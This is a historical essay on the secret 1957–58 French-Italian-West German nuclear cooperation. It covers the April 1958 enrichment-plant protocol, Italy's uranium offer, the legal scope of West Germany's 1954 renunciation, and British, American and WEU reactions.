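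The Italian Ministry of Defense described the finished structure in 1960. At the top was a Steering Committee with representatives of the three countries. Each country also had a national committee, whose head sat on the Steering Committee. The Steering Committee began work in January 1958, and an Italian still chaired it in May 1960. It is a little surprising that the weakest partner held the chair for so long, but perhaps neither France nor West Germany wanted the other to hold it.

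Six study commissions did the detailed work, with working groups and subgroups beneath them. They covered air forces and air defence, rockets and missiles, scientific research and its applications, land forces, naval forces, and electronics. A separate group advised the Steering Committee on legal, administrative and financial questions.

The Italian memorandum covers transport aircraft, helicopters, anti-tank weapons, rifle cartridges and minesweeping. It also mentions that the Germans were studying a one-man weapon against low-flying aircraft, possibly with an atomic warhead, and that engineers were working on ways to protect tank crews from atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It does not mention a jointly owned bomb, although the Wilson Center's digital archive, which published it, catalogues it as an account of progress towards "co-owned nuclear weapons".

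### Weapons or ships' engines?

The research commission is the one relevant to the nuclear part of the agreement, but reports of its task conflict. David Bruce, the American ambassador in Bonn, told Washington on 25 January that a civilian commission would be "responsible for research and development [of] nuclear weapons". Umberto Grazzi, an Italian diplomat, told Rome on 15 February that the commission would study only atomic propulsion. Moretti cites both reports but does not say which is correct.

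Grazzi's version is suspiciously close to the German one. He wrote three days after the German ambassador had told the WEU about submarines and other ships, so he may have been repeating what the Germans were telling everyone. Bruce had not been in the room either, and he may have heard a garbled or exaggerated account.

The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because compact submarine reactors generally run on enriched uranium, as the American navy's did. A government that wanted an enrichment plant for weapons could therefore cite ship propulsion as an acceptable reason to have one.

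The officers' behaviour in March gives some support to Bruce. According to CVCE, the three governments assured the WEU at a meeting in Rome on 6 March that their cooperation followed NATO's principles and that other members could join. Three weeks later the Steering Committee met in Paris and agreed not to discuss the commission's nuclear work with representatives of NATO or the WEU. The committee said this was to avoid misunderstandings.

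Moretti interprets this charitably, suggesting that the officers were less inclined than politicians and diplomats to mislead their allies about research that was probably "very modest and primitive". He may be right about the research, since the commission was only two months old. But the German ambassador had already told the WEU about ship propulsion, so the officers would have had little to keep quiet about if the commission had been working on nothing else.

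Such a commission is also hard to reconcile with the suspension the ministers had just agreed. They may have meant to stop any move towards production while letting scientists continue their studies. Or they may have wanted to be able to tell the Americans truthfully that the nuclear part was on hold, though they soon resumed it.

### The April protocol

On 8 April 1958, eleven weeks after the Bonn meeting, the ministers signed another protocol and agreed to share the cost of an isotope separation plant in France. Soutou considers this the only F-I-G nuclear project that the evidence firmly establishes.

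The protocol revived the isotope separation plant that France had failed to get through Euratom. According to CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, the Euratom plant would have supplied enriched uranium for any civil or military programme. Under the protocol, three countries would pay for the plant instead of six.

Defence ministers signed the April protocol, whereas civilian officials and diplomats had negotiated Euratom. A gaseous diffusion plant can produce fuel for power stations or, with more stages, uranium for bombs, so its purpose depends heavily on who orders it and at what level of enrichment. Moretti interprets the protocol as a renewed commitment to military nuclear cooperation. He also calls it a "theoretical" leap forward, which is fair because the plant did not yet exist.

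France built the plant without its two partners, at Pierrelatte in the south of the country. According to *Enriched Uranium* (1967), an article in the Christchurch newspaper *Press*, it started producing uranium enriched above 90 per cent on 29 March 1967, almost nine years after the April protocol. German and Italian money might have sped up the work, but in 1958 the partners were being asked to pay for uranium that they would not receive for years.

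### Who would pay, and who would own what?

Accounts of F-I-G often give the cost shares as 45 per cent each for France and West Germany and 10 per cent for Italy. These figures are plausible given what each country could afford, but they are usually cited with too little evidence. Neither Moretti's chapter nor Soutou's essay gives any percentages.

The ministers may also have left the financial terms unfinished in April. Italian representatives were still negotiating Italy's contribution in June, and at the end of July the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, invited German defence officials to discuss the technical and financial details of the enrichment programme. The 45-45-10 split is best treated as unconfirmed, because it may have been a firm clause, a working assumption or something negotiators settled on later.

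Ownership of the plant is even less clear. Moretti calls it French throughout, and the Italians negotiated for a quantity of uranium, not for a share in the plant. This suggests that the partners would have helped pay for the plant and received part of its output without owning any of it.

For a country interested in weapons, knowing how to enrich uranium could be more useful than receiving the uranium itself. A delivery is enough for only a limited number of bombs, while a country that has learned to make the porous barriers and run thousands of pumps without leaks can build its own plant. The French had good reason to guard that knowledge, but the German chemists and machine-tool makers whose help they wanted could hardly have worked on the plant without learning how it functioned.

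Moretti and Soutou mention no rule on who would own the resulting inventions or be free to use them elsewhere. Perhaps the CEA meant to deal with this in the talks it proposed for the summer. The Italian Ministry of Defense recalled in 1960 that Italy had known it could not afford large commitments but had expected to gain important information about new weapons through exchanges. That expectation applied to F-I-G as a whole and gave Italy no right to the secrets of the enrichment plant.

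### Sixty kilograms for Italy

The only detailed offer on record comes from a meeting in June 1958. Representatives of the CNRN, Italy's civilian committee for nuclear research, agreed that Italy would pay about 10 billion lire a year towards the plant in return for "60 kilograms of uranium enriched at 95 per cent". Moretti takes these figures from earlier work by Nuti.

Moretti describes the payment as yearly but gives no period for the uranium, so it is not certain that Italy would have received 60 kilograms every year. The price makes an annual delivery more likely. The yearly payment of 10 billion lire was about $16 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 625 lire to the dollar. If Italy received 60 kilograms for each payment, the uranium would have cost about $270,000 a kilogram. If it paid for five years and received 60 kilograms once, the price would have been more than $1.3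 million a kilogram. But the plant could deliver nothing while it was under construction, so in either case Italy would have had to pay for several years before receiving any uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, later defined a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in production. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Sixty kilograms of uranium enriched to 95 per cent contains 57 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 2.3 significant quantities.

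Soutou uses a less cautious measure when he discusses a French contract with Iraq in the 1970s, counting just over 50 kilograms of 93 per cent uranium as enough for four or five bombs. By that measure, the Italian share would have been enough for about five. The difference between the two figures depends mostly on how skilled one assumes the bomb-makers to be. Italy had very few physicists willing to do such work, so the IAEA's figure is probably more realistic for Italy in 1958.

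The high enrichment does not prove that the Italians wanted a bomb, because some research and ship reactors also use such uranium, and a civilian body had agreed to the payment. But Italy could already buy cheap American uranium for peaceful purposes, subject to safeguards. Freedom from those safeguards is the most obvious benefit Italy could have gained by paying France so much more.

The offer was not yet an Italian commitment. At the end of August the Italian defence staff had still not decided whether to send its assessment of the June meeting to the cabinet, and Italy later withdrew from the financing. The 60 kilograms were therefore part of a bargain that officials had made under the protocol signed by the ministers, apparently without the Italian government's approval.

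The figure of 10 billion lire also allows a rough check on the reported cost shares. If Italy was paying a tenth, the three countries would together have had to pay 100 billion lire a year, or about $160 million. If they had divided the uranium in the same proportions, the plant would have had to produce 600 kilograms for every 60 that went to Italy. These numbers are large for a first European plant. They do not rule out the 10 per cent share, but they are a reason to be wary of combining it with the June figures as if both came from the same document.

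### Access to the weapons

Soutou thinks it clear that West Germany and Italy would have had some access to the nuclear arms the project produced, although a share of the uranium would not in itself have given them a weapon. He describes two ways this might have worked. Under a dual-key system, France and the partner would both have had to agree before anyone could fire a weapon. Alternatively, France would have stored the bombs on its own territory in normal times and handed them over in a crisis or a war.

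Germany and Italy would have had good reason to care whether the bombs were held under a dual key or kept in France. With a dual key, a German or Italian unit might have had the weapon close at hand, though France could still have stopped it from being used. If the bombs stayed in France, the two countries would have depended on a French government to send them across the border just when it might want every bomb for itself, and they already had much the same worry about the Americans.

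Soutou does not attribute either arrangement to the protocols of November or April, and he concedes that nobody knows exactly how far the three countries intended to go beyond the enrichment plant. His account of the bombs is best read as his judgement of where the project was heading. By the summer of 1958 officials had put a price on the uranium, but neither he nor Moretti mentions any agreed terms for the warheads.

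## How could West Germany take part after renouncing nuclear weapons production in 1954?

West Germany could join F-I-G because its 1954 promise ruled out only the manufacture of nuclear weapons on West German soil, and the enrichment plant was to be built in France. According to Lahti, Strauss and the foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, insisted in November 1957 that the work stay secret and respect the 1954 treaties. By her summary, the protocol of 25 November covered research on military uses of nuclear energy and was to conform to NATO and WEU rules.

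### What Adenauer promised

Adenauer made the promise in London, where nine Western governments met in the autumn of 1954 to find a new way to rearm West Germany after the European Defence Community had failed. On 2 October a dispute with the French over controls on German arms threatened to break up the talks, and Adenauer rescued them by offering not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Dulles called the offer "highly statesmanlike", though Lahti points out that Dulles had suggested something very similar to Adenauer the day before.

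HMSO's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), the British government's edition of the WEU agreements, contains the declaration of 3 October 1954 in which West Germany "undertakes not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons", or any chemical or biological ones. This one-sided statement became part of a treaty when it was annexed to Protocol III, signed in Paris on 23 October, in which the other WEU members recorded their agreement with it. West Germany also promised not to build long-range missiles, most guided missiles, larger warships or strategic bombers, and it accepted supervision.

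In the 1954 declaration, West Germany renounced producing nuclear weapons "in its territory", but the American summary of the session of 2 October omits those words and records an offer not to produce such weapons at all. Historians have attributed the territorial wording to hasty drafting, the German negotiators' preference for formulas already agreed, or a deliberate search for loopholes. Lahti finds it more convincing that the wording followed the demands of the United States, Britain and France, which had been asking for a ban on manufacture in Germany since 1950.

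West Germany's allies had little reason in 1954 to ask for a ban on more than production. The United States wanted to keep American nuclear weapons in West Germany, and a wider ban might have complicated that. West Germany also seemed unlikely to import nuclear weapons, because American law prohibited their export and France was not yet making any.

The declaration does not mention research, paying for another country's programme, production abroad, possession or use. People often describe it as broader than it was. For example, the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' online copy of the text, *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), says that West Germany renounced the development and use of atomic weapons as well as their production. In the West German parliament, Adenauer encouraged this impression by presenting his promise as a general renunciation.

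### Restricted items made in France

The American embassy in Paris reported in a telegram of 1 March 1957 that Bourgès-Maunoury saw no obstacle to making restricted items in France and testing them in Algeria. He was relying on the geographical limit of West Germany's renunciation.

He may well have been thinking of missiles, since West Germany had promised not to make most guided ones. But the same three words limit both of Adenauer's promises, so if they allowed a joint missile, they would also allow a joint warhead.

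The diary of Herbert Blankenhorn, West Germany's representative at NATO, casts some doubt on Bourgès-Maunoury's assurance that the programme excluded atomic materials. That January, Blankenhorn wrote that Strauss and Bourgès-Maunoury had agreed to cooperate on missiles and nuclear armaments, and that German experts were to join the French work in the Sahara. The entry, which Lahti cites, supports historians who suspect that the Colomb-Béchar agreement had a nuclear side.

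American diplomats were slow to connect these points. On the same day as the telegram about restricted items, the Paris embassy told Washington that it had seen no sign that France was helping the Germans make atomic weapons. The memorandum that Isenbergh forwarded in August compared the two telegrams and concluded that West Germany might be able to evade the restrictions "with the connivance of the French", although the embassy thought this unlikely.

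### Money and scientists

Paying for an enrichment plant in France was the easiest form of participation to reconcile with the 1954 renunciation. France had kept its right to make nuclear weapons, and West Germany would not be manufacturing anything on its own territory. According to Strauss's memoirs, Chaban-Delmas made this argument in April 1958, telling his colleagues that the 1954 treaties were no obstacle to German efforts abroad.

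Even a plant in West Germany might have been lawful. The protocol's list of banned weapons includes factories "earmarked solely for their production", whereas the European Defence Community treaty had also covered factories used primarily for that purpose. A plant that made some fuel for power stations could therefore have fallen outside the protocol's ban.

German scientists could also work on a French bomb in France, because the promise depended on where the work was done, not who did it. But making even one special component for a French warhead in West Germany would have broken the promise, because the protocol counts any part or device "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" an atomic weapon as an atomic weapon itself.

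Calculations and laboratory experiments were legally safer, since the protocol exempts equipment used for scientific research. A physicist could have learned to design a warhead in France and continued studying the problem in Karlsruhe. For a country with almost no experience of weapons work, this was probably a greater opportunity than the right to pay for a plant.

### Uranium and warheads

Receiving enriched uranium is a harder case. Under the protocol, uranium counts as nuclear fuel once more than 2.1 per cent of it is uranium-235. Nuclear fuel does not in itself count as a weapon, but material "primarily useful in" a weapon does. Uranium enriched to 95 per cent, the level in the Italian offer of June 1958, could easily fall under that definition unless the buyer had a suitable reactor. Even then, the ban was on manufacture, so importing the uranium would not have broken it, though shaping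 the uranium into a bomb core in West Germany would have.

In 1954 Adenauer had separately assured the allies that West Germany would keep its stocks of nuclear material small, but only for two years. The allies had no right to check whether it did, and the assurance had expired by the time of the April protocol.

Such uranium could be used to propel ships as well as to make bombs, and the German ambassador had cited ship propulsion to the WEU in February 1958. That April, Strauss asked for the secret clauses to mention only military uses of nuclear energy in general, not warheads, so that he could talk about ships' engines and mobile reactors if the text leaked.

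This cover story had a flaw, because West Germany had also promised not to build submarines of more than 350 tons, and the first American nuclear submarine displaced about ten times as much. But the submarine limit was easier to change than the ban on atomic weapons. The WEU Council could relax the limits on ships, missiles and aircraft by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The British minister Edward Heath told parliament that the Council had amended this list four times since 1954 (Hansard, 1961). The protocol provides no such procedure for atomic weapons.

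The treaty is least clear about finished warheads. In November 1954 the British MP Woodrow Wyatt asked Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, whether West Germany could hold nuclear weapons without NATO's approval. Eden replied that it could not, and that the approval would have to be unanimous (Hansard, 1954). Another MP, Sydney Silverman, then asked him to confirm that, apart from manufacture, the treaties restricted West Germany no more than anyone else. Instead of answering this, Eden said that the treaty members would have complete information about one another's controlled arms.

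Eden's first answer had some basis. WEU officials had to compare the arms of troops under NATO command with the quantities that NATO recognised as necessary, and NATO decides by consensus. But the article he cited, on the inspectors' duties, contains nothing about a vote in NATO. The French government maintained in 1955 that the unanimous decision would have to come from the WEU. According to Lahti, the State Department tried to keep the matter out of the "public spotlight" until the agreements were ratified. American officials were still unsure of their position in March 1956.

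Storing the warheads in France would have avoided much of this trouble, because West Germany would have held no nuclear stock in peacetime and its allies would have had nothing to approve. The ministers may have had this in mind. The French later told Dirk Stikker, a former NATO secretary-general, that Strauss and Chaban-Delmas had agreed that France would "earmark" some weapons for West Germany in return for money and technical help. This account reached the West German foreign minister in a report from his London embassy in October 1964. It is late and second-hand, but it fits the gap in the treaty well.

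### What the inspectors could check

Protocol IV created an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check that West Germany kept its promises and that no member held more controlled arms than it was allowed. On paper, its inspectors had free access on demand to factories and depots, could examine the accounts, and were supposed to visit at irregular intervals. Members had to give the location of every plant on the European mainland that made controlled arms. The agency had to report any forbidden production it found at once, and the WEU Council could then act by majority vote. A warhead factory in West Germany would therefore have been at serious risk of discovery.

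F-I-G needed no such factory, and the agency's inspections would have missed most of its nuclear part. The inspectors could work only on the European mainland, so they could not go to Algeria, where Bourgès-Maunoury proposed to hold the tests. NATO, rather than the agency, inspected the forces and depots under NATO command, which included almost all West German fighting units. The protocol also limited the agency's inspections to finished arms and components, "not to processes", and exempted materials for civilian use. Enriching uranium is a process, and the enriched uranium from the plant in France could have passed as civilian for years.

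Once a member that had kept the right to make nuclear weapons moved from experiments to production, the WEU Council could decide by majority vote how many it might keep on the European mainland. This would have applied to French warheads stored in France, including any set aside for a partner, but the rule did not let the Council decide who could use them.

In practice the agency was still developing its inspections and had trouble reconciling the contents of ordinary depots, so it was in no position to uncover a secret nuclear partnership. CVCE's *Armaments control* describes the agency's inspection of French factories in the spring of 1958 as an "exercise". The inspectors also wanted French officials to accept that the depot checks of late 1957 had been real inspections, and they found considerable differences between the stocks France had declared and the depots' own records. The inspection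 rules, published in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1960), allowed national authorities to warn a site of a coming visit unless the agency's director asked them not to.

### How long would the promise last?

Adenauer came to hold that his promise was conditional. He invoked *rebus sic stantibus*, the legal principle that a state may be released from a treaty if the circumstances behind it change fundamentally. He said Dulles had told him in London that the promise would hold only on this basis. He told President Kennedy the same on 21 November 1961, at a meeting where, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary, Kennedy wanted to know whether West Germany would continue to keep the promise.

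Nobody has confirmed Adenauer's story, and some people who were present doubted that there was any such understanding. A State Department study of 1962 found no trace of the remark in the conference records, though the note-takers had stopped writing at one point, and Dulles had died in 1959. The treaty's text does little to support Adenauer's account. The treaty was to remain in force for fifty years, and it included a way to relax the limits on ships and missiles but none for atomic weapons.

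The principle does not depend on an explicit clause, however. The State Department's lawyers called it "highly controversial" in 1962, but an international court had recognised it thirty years earlier, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later included a narrow version. The circumstances that mattered most to West Germany in 1954 were the allies' promises to protect it and to support German reunification. If the United States had withdrawn its protection, Adenauer would have had a respectable case. He would have had a much weaker one if he had claimed only that American promises had become less believable after Sputnik.

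Lahti thinks the argument was most useful to West Germany in bargaining, because it tied the country's non-nuclear status to American protection. In his memoirs, Strauss linked the conditional promise to the cooperation with France and Italy, listing both among the things that made up for West Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958, though, the ministers treated the promise as still in force and planned around its wording. A joint project could give West Germany experience and uranium to fall back on if the promise ever ended.

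### Within the treaty or around it

On one reading, F-I-G respected the treaty. The drafters had dealt with manufacture, stocks and imports separately and banned only manufacture. The three Western powers had chosen that limit themselves, partly for their own convenience, and France had openly kept its right to produce. Lahti comes close to this view when she calls the declaration "no definitive 'no' to nuclear weapons" and describes Adenauer and Strauss as prepared to use the options it left open.

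The opposite reading is that the arrangement made the treaty ineffective. The renunciation was meant to reassure the neighbours that West Germany would not have nuclear weapons of its own. A partner that pays for the uranium, sends scientists and has warheads available across the border has almost everything except the factory. On this view, the word "evade" in the American memorandum of August 1957 was accurate.

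The first reading is stronger for the enrichment plant, because nothing in the protocol stopped West Germany from paying for it. The second becomes more convincing the closer the project came to warheads, mainly because of the secrecy. Eden had assured parliament that NATO and the WEU would know in advance of any proposal to give German forces nuclear weapons. A private promise to reserve some for them would have bypassed that safeguard without breaking the ban on manufacture.

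The other WEU members could not easily have closed this loophole. The protocol allowed the Council to define the banned weapons more precisely, but it set no special voting rule for this. The decision therefore had to be unanimous, so either France or West Germany could have blocked it.

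## What did Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union know, and what did they do?

Britain was the first of the other WEU members to suspect anything. On 19 February 1957, a month after the ministers' visit to Colomb-Béchar, the American embassy in London reported that the Foreign Office had asked the French about rumours of arms talks with the Germans. Bourgès-Maunoury had answered that a small committee would consider joint work on items such as guided weapons and light tanks. The British official who passed this on wanted to know what the Americans thought, and admitted to some apprehension about what the Germans might go on to produce.

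### Britain's three worries

A week later the Foreign Office gave a fuller explanation. The London embassy reported three worries on 26 February, and Isenbergh sent Washington a summary in August.

The British expected West Germany to become the leading partner. They feared that in about ten years it would have weapons from the joint research and would have got round its promise on atomic, biological and chemical arms. The Foreign Office would have preferred a wider research programme in the WEU or NATO, which would tie both France and West Germany to their other allies.

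But joining a wider programme would have been awkward for Britain. It received American secrets that the continental allies did not, and the Americans would worry that these might leak once British scientists were working with French and German ones. The Foreign Office also worried that Soviet leaders might feel threatened if West Germany seemed about to obtain nuclear weapons outside a general European defence effort.

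The officials who prepared Isenbergh's file found no earlier mention of possible Franco-German nuclear work in their records. The American summary includes no British evidence for such work. The British may have guessed what the two countries had to offer each other, and some British ministers had recently had a similar idea. In a note to *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959*, Melissen cites cabinet papers from the end of 1956, when members of Anthony Eden's government briefly considered working with the WEU on a European nuclear force.

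By early March 1957, Britain had opened separate talks with France and with West Germany about joint weapons work. It hoped to merge them into one three-country arrangement, but by August it had only separate arrangements, including a joint steering committee with the Germans. These gave the British some idea of what each country was doing without endangering their ties with the United States, but did not get them into the Franco-German committee.

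### Washington is slow to worry

The American embassy in Paris dismissed the British suspicion within days, telling Washington on 1 March that nothing justified linking the Franco-German work with the fourth-country problem. It thought France was unlikely to help Germany with atomic weapons, and it urged the United States to support the programme for its military, economic and political advantages.

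In July Robert Schaetzel, who dealt with atomic energy at the State Department, asked for an up-to-date report. Officials in Paris compiled one from telegrams and NATO papers. They left out the protocol that France and West Germany had signed at Baden-Baden on 6 June, presumably because they had not heard of it. Isenbergh asked the head of the embassy's political section whether the judgement of 1 March still held. The section head knew of nothing to change it and suggested asking two colleagues, but it was August and both were away. Embassy officials had learned very little about the project in five months and took the lack of news as reassurance.

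The officials also summarised American policy as they understood it: the United States should not oppose Franco-German collaboration on new weapons, but an exchange of atomic data among the WEU countries would raise serious problems. The Americans could easily hold both views while the project seemed to be about tanks and missiles. They had not worked out what to do if it included nuclear weapons, a question they had to settle within a few months.

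### What the partners told Dulles

The Germans raised the subject with the Americans before the three defence ministers had signed. In Washington in late November, Brentano told Dulles that France had proposed joint basic research and that a planned European arms research centre would work on medium-range missiles, among other things. He said that West Germany also wanted to take part in military nuclear research. Dulles replied that it would be wasteful for one NATO country after another to develop nuclear weapons.

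The American record of this talk is dated 21 November, but *Efforts of the United States to Strengthen the Alliance*, a US State Department list of the published documents, dates Brentano's visit to 23–24 November. Either way, the Americans knew before the protocol of 25 November that something nuclear was under discussion.

The Italians were more reluctant. On 6 December Giuseppe Pella, the Italian foreign minister, admitted to Dulles that the three countries' talks about "modern weapons" had dealt with atomic warheads as well as missiles. In his chapter for Bini and Londero, Moretti draws on the diary of Manlio Brosio, the Italian ambassador in Washington, and writes that Pella confessed "almost hat in hand", and only because Dulles insisted. Dulles asked that there be no surprises at the NATO summit ten days later.

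Adenauer raised the matter himself when he met Dulles in Paris on 14 December. In mid-November he had told a French minister that West Germany would join the project but wanted no trouble with the White House. According to Dulles's record of the talk, the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Chancellor Adenauer* (1957), Adenauer mentioned a proposal for France, Germany and Italy to do research on nuclear weapons. He did not know whether the Americans had been properly informed about it, and he promised to see that they were. He thought that any such project should be open to other countries.

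Adenauer called the agreement a proposal, although his defence minister had signed it nineteen days earlier. He may have been playing it down, or he may have meant that no research had begun, which was probably true.

Dulles answered that he knew about the plan in a general way. He wondered aloud about a "nuclear weapons authority" that would include the three countries, the United States and Britain. He said this might be the best way to control the undue spread of nuclear weapons. Adenauer was delighted. Dulles stressed that it was purely a personal thought. He had reason to be careful, because American law still prohibited most of what such an authority would presumably have done.

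According to the Wilson Center's summary of his memorandum, Dulles expressed reservations about the project. The record contains no open objection, but he wanted to bring in two more members, which suggests that he did not want the three countries to go ahead alone. He apparently thought the United States would have more influence over a European nuclear project from inside it.

The two men also discussed who should decide whether to fire. Adenauer thought the decision belonged with the American president, but that the French, for example, should have some say if they had the weapons. He evidently already considered a French bomb possible.

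### The offer at the NATO summit

NATO's heads of government met in Paris from 16 to 19 December 1957. To restore the confidence that Sputnik had shaken, the United States offered to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law required the warheads to stay in American custody, but allied units would train with the weapons that carried them. The United States also offered intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Western Europe.

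The summit agreed in principle that the alliance would establish stocks of warheads and that the missiles would go to its Supreme Commander in Europe, an American general. Each government could still decide whether to have them on its territory, and Einar Gerhardsen, the Norwegian prime minister, made clear that he wanted neither.

The American offer was a serious alternative to a European weapon. The Americans already had warheads, while the French enrichment plant was years away from producing anything. The Americans were also not asking the West Germans or Italians to break a treaty or hide anything. Adenauer told Dulles on 14 December that he expected his parliament to approve nuclear storage and launching sites in West Germany, after a debate.

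But according to the US State Department, Adenauer also said in the same conversation that he feared American opinion would change once Soviet missiles could hit the United States, and that the Americans might even leave NATO. Warheads in American custody did not remove that fear, because a future president unwilling to risk nuclear war for Europe could also refuse to release them. The offer gave the allies training, modern equipment and a better standing in the alliance, but the United States kept the final decision on using the warheads.

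France also objected that the new plan would give it the same access to warheads as Italy or West Germany, while Britain kept its own bombs and could expect closer American help. In November the French cabinet had linked a joint European programme to the way the United States and Britain discriminated against their partners. In another report from the Paris embassy, Isenbergh passed on the judgement that the Americans now had much less chance of talking France out of making nuclear weapons. Special training for French soldiers, or even custody of American-made weapons, would probably not be enough.

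Moretti finds it telling that Gaillard, speaking at the summit on 18 December, did not denounce the low rank of the F-I-G countries in the alliance. But the French government gave NATO a memorandum on joint arms production, which the WEU Council later copied into its minutes. In it, the government argued that, for economic and financial reasons, European countries could not accept having to import most of their weapons, a complaint that an American stockpile did not address.

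The memorandum invited interested allies to meet in the second half of January to agree on principles and working arrangements for a "joint regional programme". It did not mention nuclear weapons, and it acknowledged that the programme could succeed only with the active help of NATO's other members, particularly the United States. France had signed the November protocol three weeks earlier, so it was asking its allies to help plan something it had already begun with West Germany and Italy. In the event, only the three countries' defence ministers met, in Bonn on 21 January.

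The American offer probably made a European weapon less urgent for the West Germans and Italians, but four weeks later an Italian minister was still talking about one.

### Taviani names a date

On 14 January 1958 Taviani told diplomats at the American embassy in Rome that the three countries meant to produce and buy modern arms together, including missiles, jet aircraft and "nuclear energy". Each was to have a small stockpile of atomic warheads by 1963. They apparently wanted this because they no longer felt sure of the American guarantee.

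This was by far the most specific disclosure yet. Pella had admitted that warheads came up in the talks, and Adenauer had spoken of research, but Taviani described three nuclear-armed countries, one of which had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and he gave a date.

Moretti finds the disclosure both puzzlingly candid and calculated, without settling which it mainly was. Calculation seems the likelier explanation. Taviani also told the Americans that he hoped they would help France in a way that let it share its nuclear capability with West Germany and Italy, and he described Italy's part as mainly political "ballast". To get American help for the project, he had to disclose that it existed, and alarming the Americans a little might make them more willing to give it.

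Even so, he did not tell them everything. He traced the plan to "preliminary discussions by the chiefs of staff", although he and his two colleagues had signed a protocol seven weeks earlier. His date was also very optimistic, since the French enrichment plant produced no weapon-grade uranium until 1967. French plutonium might have supplied a few warheads for the partners by 1963, but only if France had been willing to share its very small stock.

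### Why the State Department did not protest

The State Department sent its instructions to the embassies in Rome and Paris on 18 January. It decided not to protest, because it thought trying to stop the three countries from making nuclear weapons might push them closer to doing so.

This was a reasonable fear, since the French would have seen an American protest as more of the discrimination they already resented. The protest would also have come a month after a summit meant to reassure the allies, and the partners could have answered that the project broke no treaty. Nor could the department be sure how serious the partners were, since its only evidence about the warheads was what Taviani had said.

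Some Americans saw advantages in the project. General Giuseppe Mancinelli, the head of the Italian defence staff, had been arguing to the US embassy in Rome since December that F-I-G could steady French policy. Ambassador Zellerbach was receptive and thought the three-country group "preferable to unilateral French achievement of independent strength". He assumed that France would share control of its weapons with its partners, which it had not clearly promised to do.

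The president was also unusually relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons to allies. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, an introduction to a collection of declassified documents, reports that Eisenhower had no objection even to a West German bomb. He thought the United States should deal with "one main enemy at a time". Most of his officials were much less comfortable. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma*, a magazine essay, even calls Eisenhower a supporter of F-I-G, but American conduct that winter looks more like toleration.

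On 28 February Ambassador Bruce advised Washington from Bonn that strong American objections might get Adenauer to reject any independent nuclear weapons effort. He warned that the Germans could take silence for consent. Bruce and his colleagues also suspected that Adenauer did not know all of Strauss's aims. They probably underestimated the chancellor, who had himself raised nuclear weapons research with Dulles eleven weeks earlier.

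Bruce was probably right about West Germany, and the department was probably right about France. Adenauer wanted no trouble with the White House, so a firm private objection could well have swayed him. The French were going to build a bomb anyway, and a protest would only have confirmed their complaint. But the department could hardly have objected in Bonn without the French finding out.

The Americans settled for discouraging the project. They told the Germans that a separate European effort made no economic sense, and they invited a senior German official to tour a factory that made Jupiter missiles. They also tried to get the project opened to more allies and tied to NATO's planning. By early March, State Department officials had clear objections to it: it left out Britain, propped up the French national programme, and might end with three more independent nuclear powers.

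### Conflicting stories in February

By the beginning of February 1958 American diplomats were hearing more, but the French and the Germans each told them that the other was pressing for the nuclear work. The French claimed not to have agreed to it, and said they feared that West Germany might use the project to get its own nuclear capability.

Some French officials were uneasy. According to the archive summary of a US Embassy Paris telegram of 1 February 1958, Jean Laloy, the head of European affairs at the French foreign ministry, told an American diplomat in confidence that he was apprehensive about the nuclear research. His ministry had also opposed the nuclear deal with Israel in 1956. Its officials had some reason to think that the defence ministry was again running its own foreign policy.

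Strauss was more open with American officials in Bonn that month, telling them that the three countries had agreed in January to divide the work and finance it together. The Germans would concentrate on tanks and anti-tank missiles, the Italians on anti-submarine equipment and the French on nuclear weapons. He said he had suggested inviting Britain to join in developing a medium-range missile, but that the Italians were against it.

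Strauss's account is hard to reconcile with the ministers' decision in January to suspend the nuclear part of the agreement. He may have been describing what they meant to do once they resumed it, or the suspension may never have applied to France's own programme, which the partners could still help to pay for. The officials who heard him told Washington that the secrecy around the agreement troubled them.

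### Questions at the WEU Council

The other WEU governments knew much less. On 29 January Sir Anthony Rumbold, the British delegate, asked at a council meeting in London whether the three partners would soon tell the other members about their agreement. British officials were already complaining that the three were keeping them out of the talks, according to the French editors of Chauvel's telegram. The partners answered on 12 February, at the next meeting that dealt with the subject.

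Zoppi, by then the Italian ambassador in London, read out a joint statement. He described the Bonn meeting and the new steering committee, which had first met in Rome six days earlier. He said the cooperation would extend to all types of arms that NATO policy covered. Research into the military use of nuclear energy was "not excluded", but the three governments had taken no decision, and any later decision would take "due account of the Paris Agreements".

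The promise to respect the Paris Agreements was weaker than it sounded, because the partners had planned the nuclear work around what West Germany had not renounced. A delegate who had forgotten the limits of the renunciation would have taken the promise to mean that West Germany would stay out of nuclear weapons altogether.

Rumbold thanked the three ambassadors and asked whether their governments had a formal agreement or only a memorandum of understanding, such as Britain had with France and with West Germany. He said his government intended to propose showing its own memoranda to the council, and asked whether the three would do the same. The British had little to lose by showing papers about conventional arms, and their offer made a refusal look suspicious. The ambassadors said they would pass the question on to their governments.

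He also asked which weapons the partners would start with. Hans von Herwarth, the West German ambassador, gave the list of missiles, aircraft and conventional equipment, and said that his government's interest in atomic energy was mainly in engines for submarines and other ships. According to the WEU Council's minutes, he introduced this remark with the words "as regards the agreement concerning atomic energy". Zoppi had just told the meeting that there was no decision about military nuclear research. If Herwarth did use those words, he came close to revealing the nuclear agreement, but Chauvel did not report them to Paris, and the phrase may be the minute-taker's. Nobody at the meeting seems to have noticed it.

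Dirk Stikker, who represented the Netherlands, was polite but uneasy. He recalled that the members had always meant such arrangements to develop within the WEU and NATO, and he called this "a matter of principle of the highest importance". In reply, Herwarth cited his instructions for the press, which he thought would answer the point. If journalists asked, he was to say that the arrangement came within the framework of both organisations.

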